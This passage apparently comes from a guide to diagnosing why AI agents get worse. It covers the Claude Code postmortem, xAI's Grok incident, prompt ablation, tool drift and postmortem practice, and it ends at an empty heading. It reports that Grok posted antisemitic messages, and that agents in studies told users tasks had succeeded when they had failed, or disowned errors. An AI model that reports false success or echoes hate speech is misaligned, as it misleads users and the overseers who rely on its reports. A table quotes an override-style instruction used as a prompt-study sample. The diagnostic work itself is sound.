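The harness sends the system prompt to the model at every step, so an added line, such as the instruction to report obstacles, can affect every decision in a run. If a new line gives the agent a 1% chance at each step of making an error it can't recover from, about 18% of 20-step runs would fail because of that line (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Harness settings can also affect every step, because they determine how long the model reasons before it acts and which earlier results stay in its context. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran one model on 169 software tasks with a small context window. The model solved 43 tasks when the harness kept the whole conversation, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and intervened whenever the agent stalled or repeated itself.

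Removing text can also affect an agent's performance. In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a harness with 27 removable parts, including tools and blocks of instructions, on a benchmark for general assistants. The success rate rose from 29% to 35% when they removed 24 of the parts, and fell to 14% when they removed all 27. The rise could be luck, since it came from the best of several cut-down versions, but the fall is probably too large to be luck.

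Other harness changes have very little effect. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, switching harness changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. But with one model, a harness called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it didn't continue answers that reached the length limit. With another model, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of those two harnesses.

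You can't predict an edit's effect from its size, so a new prompt line or default setting needs the same tests as a new model. Ordinary software checks aren't enough. Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe harness changes that increased token use by 131% and still passed every automated check, because the checks covered only whether the agent ran without errors.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem that traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

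| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change was a deliberate reduction in Claude Code's default effort setting. Claude Code sends this setting with each request, and higher effort usually means longer reasoning and better output. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic found in tests that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks, so it made medium the default. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people left it at medium, and on 7 April the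 company reversed the change.

The second change was meant to save money and time when a user returned to an old session. Anthropic's servers temporarily store their work on the earlier part of a conversation, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After an hour without activity, that work is gone and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to shorten the conversation at that point by deleting the model's old reasoning once.

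A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. For example, a programmer might come back from a long lunch and ask Claude to continue. Claude would work out why a function needed changing and edit it, but on the next turn the edit would still be in the conversation without the reason for it. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning behind the work in progress. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing stored work, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

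The third change accompanied the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. A new instruction in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no regressions.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. They could also have misled anyone who judged a repair by whether complaints stopped, because the reasoning bug remained active for three days after Anthropic restored the old effort setting on 7 April.

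The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff, many of whom were using a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed message queues on the servers, but only for Anthropic's staff. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. The engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

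Anthropic later had two models review the code changes that introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

To investigate the prompt, engineers removed lines from it and ran a broader set of tests than they had used before the release. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit in the 20 April release.

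Of the three causes, the bug has the strongest evidence, because engineers found the faulty code and could explain the symptoms. The evidence on the length limit is harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks or runs the 3% is based on. If the 3% means three percentage points, and 13% of results flip between runs as in Liu and Han's hard tasks, a paired test would need about 1,230 tasks to detect the change reliably. Anthropic still had good reason to remove the limit without waiting for stronger evidence, since it only saved a few words. The postmortem doesn't estimate how much of the decline each change caused.

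InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports two further complaints from Reddit. Some users objected that Claude Code hands tasks to the smaller model Haiku more often than they expect. These handoffs are visible only in detailed logs, and the postmortem doesn't mention them. Another user said that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and that a script to counteract them improved the output. The script targeted five habits at once, so the improvement is weak evidence for Anthropic's diagnosis, though InfoQ treats it as confirmation.

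### The audit of 6,852 session files

Outsiders had been trying to measure Claude Code's quality for months, and one public tracker ran a set of coding tasks every day. In a discussion of its results, Thariq, from the Claude Code team, confirmed an earlier harness fault that began on 26 January and ended with a rollback two days later. A co-author of the SWE-bench test warned there that the tracker seemed to run only 50 tasks once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times. If an agent solves about half its tasks, its score on 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

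The best-known outside investigation instead used records of real work. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) says that Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chip company AMD, posted the report on GitHub in early April, and that Ben Vanik did the data analysis. The full text is in benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude wrote the report from the logs of 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April, which contained 234,760 tool calls.

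| Measure | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 Mar | 8 – 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The agent used to study code before changing it, but had begun changing it straight away. The report attributes this to shorter reasoning. Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning in early March, and by 12 March the session files contained none of it. The report says this rollout "correlates precisely" with the decline. It also estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from a code attached to each block, because the code is longer when the reasoning is longer. By that estimate, the typical block had already shrunk by 67% in late February.

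Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team rejected the link to hidden reasoning. Cherny wrote that the setting changes only what users see, and that someone analyzing stored session files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. Cherny named two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning. The first was adaptive thinking, introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, which lets the model decide how long to reason. The second was the lower effort setting, which Cherny dated to 3 March.

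The dates don't fully support either side. The number of files read per edit had fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, over two weeks before Claude Code began to hide reasoning. Anthropic's three changes also came too late to explain that fall. The reasoning bug began six days before the logs end, and the length limit took effect after they end. InfoQ writes that the symptoms closely match the three causes, but only the lower effort setting was in force for much of the period the logs cover.

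Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, and Cherny later found some evidence that it was at fault. Another user had sent five sessions in which Claude invented facts, such as a version number, even though the effort setting was high. The model hadn't reasoned at all in the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One user said this helped enormously, but another still got poor results. The postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes, and the new model had arrived at the same time, so session files alone aren't enough to tell which of the two was responsible.

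The work also changed. The investigators' team ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. Based on the report's percentages, the good period contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with over 14,000 in each later period. An agent needs to read less when it writes new files than when it repairs old ones, so different projects could produce different ratios with the same agent.

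A script that stopped Claude from giving up early or disowning errors was triggered 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and never before. The team wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so it couldn't have counted earlier cases, which probably makes this striking number the least useful one.

The investigators were right that something had gone wrong, and the lower effort setting supports their suspicion of shorter reasoning. They couldn't show that hiding the reasoning caused the problem. To test Anthropic's denial, they would have needed the reasoning token count for each response, which their report asked Anthropic to provide. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Anthropic wrote in the postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models.

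### Grok's old instructions

In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes an explanation from Grok's developer, xAI. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to software that ran before the Grok bot added old instructions to its prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off.

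According to the statement, xAI "conducted multiple ablations and experiments to pinpoint the main culprits". It named three lines that instructed Grok to be blunt and not worry about offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and echo hate speech from earlier in a thread. xAI deleted the old instructions and rebuilt the software that had added them.

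Outsiders could check parts of this account. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after it blamed an "unauthorized" edit for posts about white genocide in South Africa. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes a line from that time telling Grok that it is "extremely skeptical". The same line was among the instructions that returned in July, so at least some of them were old.

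They could also see that the published prompt had changed shortly before the update. The Decoder, summarising tests by the New York Times, writes that by 6 July xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. The restored instructions were therefore added to a prompt that already pushed Grok in a similar direction. Perhaps neither set of instructions would have caused the posts alone. To find out, xAI would have had to test the prompt with both sets, with each alone and with neither. Its statement doesn't mention such a test.

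The published prompts couldn't show text that other software added later. xAI also released no results from its ablations, such as how often Grok produced extremist posts with and without each line. Engadget notes that some of the posts were unprovoked, which is hard to explain by Grok echoing other users. xAI did not reply when PolitiFact asked what it was doing about hate speech.

xAI blamed the prompt rather than the model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Ablation can show that the posts stop when a line is gone, but this doesn't clear the model. Another model might have read the same three lines and been merely rude. The test would be to give several models the same prompt, and outsiders knew too little about how xAI had trained Grok to judge its part in the result.

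### Removing a prompt line by line

Anthropic and xAI both used prompt ablation. An investigator runs the full prompt on a set of tests, removes one line, runs the same tests again, and then restores the line before removing the next. If the agent does better without a line, that line may have caused the failure.

Testing a prompt line by line can take many runs. Suppose the refund shop's prompt has 30 lines and one of them raises the failure rate from 8% to 11%. The shop needs about 1,630 runs per version, so testing the full prompt and 30 versions that each omit one line would take about 50,000 runs and cost about $250,000 at $5 per run. If the shop also accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each line, it will probably flag at least one harmless line. Unless it already suspects a few lines, it should start by removing whole groups of lines, as in delta debugging.

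Removing a line also shortens the prompt, which can itself affect the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that deleting a set of instructions changes both the guidance and the length of the context. The shop can separate the two effects by testing a third version that replaces the deleted line with neutral text of the same length.

A test that checks only the final result may miss the effect of a line in the prompt. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, an agent had to fill a shopping cart at the lowest price, and its instructions included advice to look for cheaper alternatives. It found the right products, then made 26 more searches and opened 26 more product pages without changing anything. Without the advice, it chose the same products with 14 model calls instead of 43.

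### Regression models of a prompt

Instead of removing one line at a time, an investigator can test many different combinations of lines and estimate all their effects together. In March 2026, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, proposed a statistical model for this. With two lines it is

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

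where x₁ is 1 if the prompt contains the first line and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂ does the same for the second. The number b₁ is the effect of the first line alone, b₂ is the effect of the second, and b₁₂ is the extra effect of having both.

Including each prompt line in a random half of the runs can save many runs, because each run provides information about every line. About 3,260 runs in total give 1,630 with and 1,630 without each of the shop's 30 lines. But this measures a line's average effect in prompts that lack about half of the other lines, and the line may have a different effect in the full prompt. Some of these prompts might also leave out something the agent can't work without, such as the refund policy.

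Lauziere and colleagues tried the method on a very simple task, completing "3+2=". They placed up to one instruction and ten worked examples before the sum, half of them wrong, and tested all 8,192 combinations on two open models. The score was the probability of the answer "5", divided by its probability when the model saw only the sum. These are some of the estimated effects:

| Text added before the sum | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
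|---|---|---|
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | +0.05 | −3.06 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | +0.07 | −2.93 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| "1+3=2" | −0.45 | −0.75 |

Without any of these additions, the models' estimated scores were 1.60 and 3.32, so telling GPT-OSS-20B to act as an expert cut its estimated score by about 90%. The same instruction slightly helped Mistral-7B. Telling the models to subtract instead of add slightly helped both, which would be hard to predict from the instruction's wording.

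Adding up the examples' separate effects explained 72% of the variation in Mistral-7B's scores and 77% in GPT-OSS-20B's. The best statistical models that included interactions between examples explained 86% and 80%, respectively. Most interactions between two wrong examples were positive, so the second did less harm when the first was already present.

These numbers come from one sum and one token of output, and the researchers could read the exact probability of the right answer after a single run. The refund shop usually sees only success or failure, so it would need far more runs to measure effects as precisely. The researchers expect the method to work for agents' instruction files but have not tested this.

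### Lines that depend on each other and on the model

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues looked for larger interactions in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a factorial test of 27 prompts. The prompts varied in the output format, the role they gave the model and how urgent they made the task sound. Five OpenAI models each wrote 164 short programs with every prompt. The researchers added up the separate effects of the three elements and compared the total with their combined effect when all three were present.

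GPT-4o-mini scored 12.2 points lower than the separate effects predicted when the prompt asked for the program in JSON, described the model as a senior developer and stressed that the task was important. Some elements had no effect or even helped when used alone, so someone testing each one separately would have missed the problem. The 12.2 points are probably an overestimate, because this was the largest of 40 such comparisons and the researchers ran each program only once per prompt. The two GPT-4.1 models showed no such pattern, and asking for a fixed format improved o3-mini's results. All five models tested are now old.

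Anthropic's length limit may have been a similar case, since according to the postmortem it harmed coding "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing a line from the full prompt can reveal this kind of harm, but not which other lines contributed to it. Like reverting one change at a time, it also misses both lines when either one alone would cause the failure.

The same line in a prompt can also have a different effect on a new model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers tuned prompts to help particular models solve chess puzzles. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of seven other models worse, while another prompt improved all seven. According to *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026), the benefit of asking for step-by-step reasoning shrank in newer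 GPT and Mistral models but grew slightly in newer Qwen models.

The refund shop's new prompt line made no difference with the old model or the new one, but that is weak evidence about the next model. When the shop upgrades again, it should retest the lines that matter most. Anthropic wrote its length limit to restrain Opus 4.7, but the limit also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it has told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they were written for.

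## When the tools or the outside world changed

An agent can get worse even when its operator tests every edit to the prompt and harness, because other people control many of the tools and data the agent uses. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied the history of 515 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Of the tools each server began with, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and 22.1% were gone.

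The refund shop could face four kinds of change, and each needs a different comparison:

| What changed | Example | What the shop can compare |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's description | The order lookup's description now mentions customer numbers | The tool lists in the saved prompts |
| A tool's output format | The lookup returns the same order under a new field name | The tool's raw results and the text the model received |
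| A tool's behaviour, behind the same interface | The refund tool starts rejecting amounts over $50 | Both versions' responses to the same call |
| The data or the requests | A sale brings in more complicated requests | Failure rates on the same kind of request |

A change in a tool's behaviour can be hard to spot because the prompt may look the same as before. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives an example from DBHub, which connects agents to databases. Version 0.22.2 let a certain call change a database even in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 rejected the same call in all five trials, although the model saw the same interface. An agent that relied on the bug would start to fail after the upgrade.

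Rolling back a tool can also cause problems. When an agent asks GitHub's server for a new code repository and gives only a name, version 1.4 makes the repository private, but version 1.3 makes it public. If the operator returns to 1.3 while such a request is waiting for approval, the agent could publish code that should have stayed private.

### A lookup that wrongly finds nothing

Suppose the shop's order service renames a field in its results from "orders" to "purchases", and nobody updates the harness. A customer then asks for a refund on a broken kettle:

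1. The model calls the order lookup with the customer's correct email address.
2. The service finds the order and returns it under "purchases", with the web's standard code for success.
3. The harness looks for "orders". Its programmer had treated a missing list as an empty one, so the harness passes the model an empty list instead of an error.
4. The model infers that the customer has never ordered anything, which is reasonable given what it received.
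5. The agent replies that it can't find an order, and the run ends normally.

The log shows a successful tool call and a completed run. If the shop saved only the text the model received, the trace would support the agent's answer. The shop can find the fault by also saving the service's raw response. It could also look up a known test order every hour and raise an alarm if the result is empty.

Real services fail in similar ways when an agent words a request slightly wrong. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database of people for the job level "vp" and got 28,417 results. A search for "vice_president" returned none, but both responses reported success.

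They then sent 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. All 111 calls that broke a rule in a tool's machine-readable definition produced an error. Of the 61 calls that broke a rule stated only in the tool's description, 44 failed silently. In full runs, agents noticed 12% of silent failures and repaired none. In 41% of cases, they wrongly told the user that nothing existed.

Adding the accepted values to the definition cut the failures from 88 of 88 attempts to none of 89. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company that carried the calls, and could test only services available through it, so the failure rates may differ elsewhere. The repair is still easy enough to be worth trying.

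*Outcome Monitors* (2026) roughly indicates how common such failures are. Its detector flagged 0.80% of real recorded tool responses that were marked as successful, including some that contained error messages. If that rate applied independently to every call, about 15% of runs with 20 tool calls would include at least one suspicious response.

### Experiments with changed tools

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, made several kinds of change separately. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 300 requests that each needed one tool call:

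| Change | Correct calls before | Correct calls after |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Renamed and reordered inputs | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| A similar tool added to the list | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All of these | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The "before" scores differ by up to a point even though nothing had changed, so the first two drops could easily be noise. Adding a similar tool caused most of the decline. An investigator who checks only the tools the agent is supposed to use could miss this cause.

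*MCPEvol-Bench* tested 12 models on longer tasks. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 modify 123 real MCP servers in up to five rounds, for example by adding tools, inputs or new descriptions. Another model scored each run from 1 to 10. After five rounds, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Again, adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points, while removing one lowered them by 0.13.

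Rewritten tool descriptions lowered scores by 0.81 points, a much larger effect than in the smaller study. In one example, the agent had a tool for finding train tickets. With the original description, it asked for all trains between Beijing and Shanghai. The new description mentioned another tool for looking up station codes. The agent used that second tool, searched between just one station in each city and missed the other trains.

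The benchmark probably exaggerates the harm that updates do. The researchers checked that agents could do the tasks with the original tools, which gives those tools an advantage over any other version. When they tested real older versions of the servers, GPT-5.4 scored 6.63, compared with 7.56 on the current ones. Switching to older versions therefore lowered the score too, which may be because the tasks suited the version they were written for.

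### When the agent remembers the old tool

The agents in these experiments had no memory of the tools from before the change. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that did. In one run, an agent scheduled a meeting and listed the participants under "attendees". The calendar service then renamed that field "guests". The tool definition in the agent's next prompt showed the new name, but the agent wrote "attendees" again. The service ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that everything was arranged.

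The researchers tested six models on seven changes of this kind. In some tasks, the documentation didn't explain what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. On these tasks, agents with up-to-date experience of the tool succeeded 100% of the time, agents with no experience 63%, and agents with outdated experience 23%. When the definition showed a changed field or value, nearly all the agents without experience succeeded, but outdated experience still cut the success rate to 49%. With complete documentation, agents reported success in 347 of the 348 runs that failed because of outdated experience.

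The researchers built their services to accept outdated calls without an error, which is close to a worst case, and they tested none of the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Still, the results suggest a gap in how the refund shop tests its agent. If every test starts with an empty memory, both the old and new tools will pass. Live runs will fail because, unlike the tests, they combine the new tool with old memories.

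Clearing the memory would stop these failures, but it would also delete experience that is useful with other tools. The shop should test both versions of the tool with and without the agent's memory before it decides what to revert. Telling the agents about the update barely helped in the experiment. Having them check the stored result after each change was effective, but it more than doubled the number of model calls, which may be worthwhile for refunds.

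### Correct answers at two to three times the price

A change can also cause harm even when every answer stays correct. LiteLLM makes a gateway, software that passes requests from many programs to many model providers. In July 2026, a new version greatly increased some customers' Claude Code bills (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026, *Incident Report*).

As in the earlier Claude Code incident, the cost depended on the provider's cache, which stores its work on the conversation so far. The provider can reuse this work only up to the point where a new prompt first differs from the old one. Reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price, while adding one costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal price, depending on how long the provider keeps it.

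On 28 May, Claude Code began inserting system messages partway through conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted them, but older models on Amazon's Bedrock service rejected them with an error. Claude Code sent them to older models anyway if a customer's alias hid which model was in use. One customer wrote a patch that moved every system message to the start of the prompt, and LiteLLM included the patch in its 4 July release.

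The errors stopped. But Claude Code added a system message about every three turns, and each message now changed the start of the prompt, so the provider could no longer reuse its cached work on the conversation. For the customers who reported the problem, the cache hit rate fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending rose two- to threefold.

These figures are consistent with each other. If the hit rate is the share of input tokens read from the cache, and the provider charges the 1.25 rate to store all the others, the average price of an input token rises from about 0.22 to between 0.73 and 0.96 times the normal price. That is a 3.4- to 4.5-fold increase. The total bill would rise less because output tokens cost the same as before.

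A customer noticed the higher spending on 6 July and reported it on 8 July. LiteLLM found the cause that day and released a fix two days later. Its engineers had tested the original patch with single requests and confirmed that it turned an error into a success, but their automated tests and monitoring didn't measure cache reads. They now run a weekly test that fails if the error rate, cache use, response time or spending leaves its normal range.

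An operator that tracks only whether answers are acceptable would not have detected a regression here, because that measure did not decline. The wrong measure can even improve when an agent gets worse. In the kettle example, an agent that can't find any orders can't pay any refunds by mistake, so a shop that monitors only wrongly paid refunds would see that number fall to zero.

The shop should therefore also track the share of lookups that return nothing, the share of requests that end in a refund, and the cost per run. Each measure adds false alarms, so the shop needs stricter thresholds, as it does when it tests many slices.

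### Errors that the agent leaves behind

An agent changes its own environment. If the refund agent wrongly marks an order as "already refunded", the next run will read that note and may refuse a valid request. The failure rate can then rise for weeks without any new release.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with coding agents, using 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains. Most chains had three bugs, and the fixes within a chain touched some of the same code. In one condition, the researchers reset the code before each bug and applied the developers' own fixes for the earlier ones. In the other, the agent continued from the code it had left after working on the earlier bugs. Across seven models and three ways of managing context, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting from the reset code and 36.5% when continuing from their own.

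The gap grew along the chain, as the results for Claude Opus 4.7 show:

| Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, with the developers' earlier fixes | 60% | 68% | 72% |
| Inherited from the agent | 60% | 38% | 24% |

The later bugs were no harder in themselves, since the agent did better on them when it started from the reset code. Of the failures on second and third bugs, 48% were on bugs the same agent had fixed from the reset code. The researchers blame those failures on the inherited code, but some are probably due to chance, because agents' results vary between identical runs.

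Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found a smaller effect and a more specific cause. They ran 1,996 tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's. The agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass.

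About two-thirds of the inherited versions already failed some of those earlier tests. When the inherited code passed them all, agents did about as well as when they started from the developers' code. The harm therefore seems to come from unrepaired mistakes rather than from code that is hard to build on. ChainSWE's gap may be larger partly because it selects bugs in overlapping code, where an earlier mistake is more likely to matter.

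For the refund shop, restoring last week's model and prompt may not restore last week's failure rate, because the wrong notes are still in the records. The shop can run the current agent on a clean copy of its records and on the live copy. If the agent fails more often on the live copy, the shop needs to repair the records and fix whatever put the errors in them.

The computer that runs the agent is also part of the environment. ChainSWE gave every agent the same hardware and a limit of 100 turns and 30 minutes per bug. Without such controls, a slower machine can make an agent look worse. Suppose 6% of an agent's successful runs take between 25 and 30 minutes. On a machine that takes 20% longer, all of those runs would exceed the limit and count as failures. In the earlier study of scientific agents, a busy machine did change the results. An investigator should record the processor, memory,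 time limit and number of parallel runs along with the configuration.

### More hard requests or a worse agent

Unlike the result of the shop's weekly test, its live failure rate also depends on what customers ask. Suppose the agent fails on 5% of simple requests and 20% of complex ones. Complex requests make up 20% of the total in a normal week and 60% during the sale:

- Normal week: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%
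- Sale week: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%

The live failure rate rises by six points although the agent is exactly as good as before.

The overall success rate can fall even when every part of a system improves, an effect called Simpson's paradox. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example with two data centres. One goes from 40 successes in 50 requests to 45 in 50, and the other from 10 in 20 to 55 in 100. Both improve, but the total success rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7% because the weaker centre now handles most of the requests.

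Reweighting removes the effect of the mix of requests. The shop counts each simple request from the sale week twice (80%/40%) and each complex one as a third of a request (20%/60%), so that the mix matches the normal week's. In the first example, the reweighted failure rate is 8%, which shows that the agent hasn't changed. In the data centre example, the reweighted success rate is 80%, well above the original 71.4%.

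If the agent also got worse, the shop may want to divide the rise between the two causes. Suppose the agent's failure rates rise to 6% on simple requests and 25% on complex ones:

| | Normal mix | Sale mix |
|---|---|---|
| Old failure rates | 8% | 14% |
| New failure rates | 9.8% | 17.4% |

The total rise is 9.4 points. The worse agent adds 1.8 points with the normal mix but 3.4 with the sale mix, because it declined more on complex requests. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the changes can be applied, which assigns 2.6 points to the agent and 6.8 to the mix.

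Reweighting assumes that requests with the same label are equally difficult from one week to the next. If the sale's complex requests involve two discounts instead of one, the agent will fail on more of them, and the shop will wrongly conclude that the agent got worse. The labels also have to mean the same thing in both weeks. If a language model sorts the requests and its provider updates it, the mix of requests can appear to change when it hasn't.

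Both weeks must also contain every kind of request that matters. The shop can't estimate how last week's agent would have handled discount codes if nobody used one last week. Uneven weights reduce precision. If 60 complex requests are each weighted by one-third and 40 simple ones by two, the 100 requests are about as informative as 60 unweighted ones.

### Attributing a shift to its causes

Other things outside the agent may have changed along with the mix of requests. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki et al., 2021) extends the same reasoning to a chain of causes. The investigator first draws a causal graph showing which variables directly affect which others. For the refund shop, the type of request might affect the length of the order record, and both might affect whether the agent fails.

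Each variable has a mechanism, meaning the probabilities of its values given its direct causes. This graph has three:

- how common each type of request is;
- how long order records are for each type;
- how often the agent fails for each combination of type and length.

The method replaces last week's mechanisms with this week's and uses Shapley values to divide the change in the failure rate among them. When the graph contains only the request mix and the agent's failure rates, the method gives the same 6.8 and 2.6 points as before.

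*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang et al., 2022) applies this approach to a model's performance. It uses reweighting to estimate how well the model would do under combinations of old and new mechanisms that never occurred together, which avoids the need for new data for each combination.

These methods depend on an accurate graph. If the shop leaves out the length of the order records, it will blame the agent for any failures that longer records cause, as in the coat case. Any unrecorded factor that affects both the type of request and the chance of failure can lead to the same mistake. They also assume that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. This may not hold if, for example, customers start to word their requests differently because the agent has changed.

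Even with a correct graph, the agent's share of the rise combines the effects of the model, prompt, harness and tools. To separate those effects, the shop has to test different configurations.

If the old configuration still runs, the shop can avoid most of these assumptions by rerunning it on this week's records as before, but this time with a saved sample of this week's live requests. If last week's agent fails on 14% of them and this week's agent fails on 17.4%, changes to the agent account for 3.4 points of the increase, and the new requests and records account for the other 6. The shop doesn't have to sort requests into types to make this comparison.

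## What incident investigations teach

Companies that run large online services have long experience of finding out why something broke. Many employ site reliability engineers, who write software to keep the services running and investigate when they fail. After a serious incident, the engineers write a postmortem. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering, defines this as a written record of the incident, its impact, what people did to stop it, its causes and the actions that should prevent another one.

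### What goes into a postmortem

The refund shop's postmortem for its bad week might contain these entries:

| Part | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Impact | The failure rate on test requests rose from 8% to 20%. Staff are checking all live refunds since Tuesday. |
| Timeline | The model changed on Monday, the refund tool's format on Tuesday and the prompt on Thursday. |
| Trigger | The new format, which raised the failure rate from 9% to 20% |
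| Contributing factors | The new model misreads the new format. Nobody tested the two together. The refund tool allows a second payment on the same order. |
| Detection | The weekly test found the problem. No alarm had gone off. |
| Actions | The payments team restores the old format today and blocks second refunds by Friday. |

The trigger is the event that set off the failures, and the contributing factors are the conditions that let it do harm. The *Postmortem Culture* chapter in Google's later workbook gives a real example. Engineers were taking a rack of servers out of use. The automated process erased the servers' disks and then failed, so they ran it again. This time its list of machines was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no restriction". Within minutes it had erased every server of that type worldwide.

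The second run was the trigger. The contributing factors were the bug and the weak limits on how many machines the process could take offline at once. Google spent several weeks adding checks, which greatly reduced the damage from a similar incident three years later. A rule against running the process twice would have prevented the trigger but probably wouldn't have helped in the later incident.

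Google wants every action to have an owner, a priority and a result that somebody can check. An action should therefore be as specific as "block a second refund on the same order" rather than "make the agent more careful with refunds", which is too vague to check. Postmortems should also come out quickly. Google's example of a bad one came out four months after the incident, which had happened again by then.

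Google also wants postmortems to be blameless, meaning that the writer assumes everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. This helps attribution, because people who expect punishment hide what they did. If the employee who added the refund agent's prompt line keeps quiet about it, the shop will search an incomplete list of changes.

Google keeps its postmortems in a standard form, so it can count what triggered its outages. *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of these postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of outages, configuration changes 31%, changes in users' behaviour 9% and changes at service providers 5%. These figures support checking your own recent releases first. But Google runs most of its own systems, so providers probably trigger a larger share of incidents at a company that rents its model.

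Google's rule of restoring service before diagnosing the problem can make the diagnosis harder. If the shop reverts the model, the prompt and the tool together on Friday night, the failures stop, but the shop can't tell which reversion helped. It should still revert all three if customers are losing money, but it should first save the bad configuration, the traces and a copy of the order records so that it can test each change separately in a test account the next week.

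### The dispute over root causes

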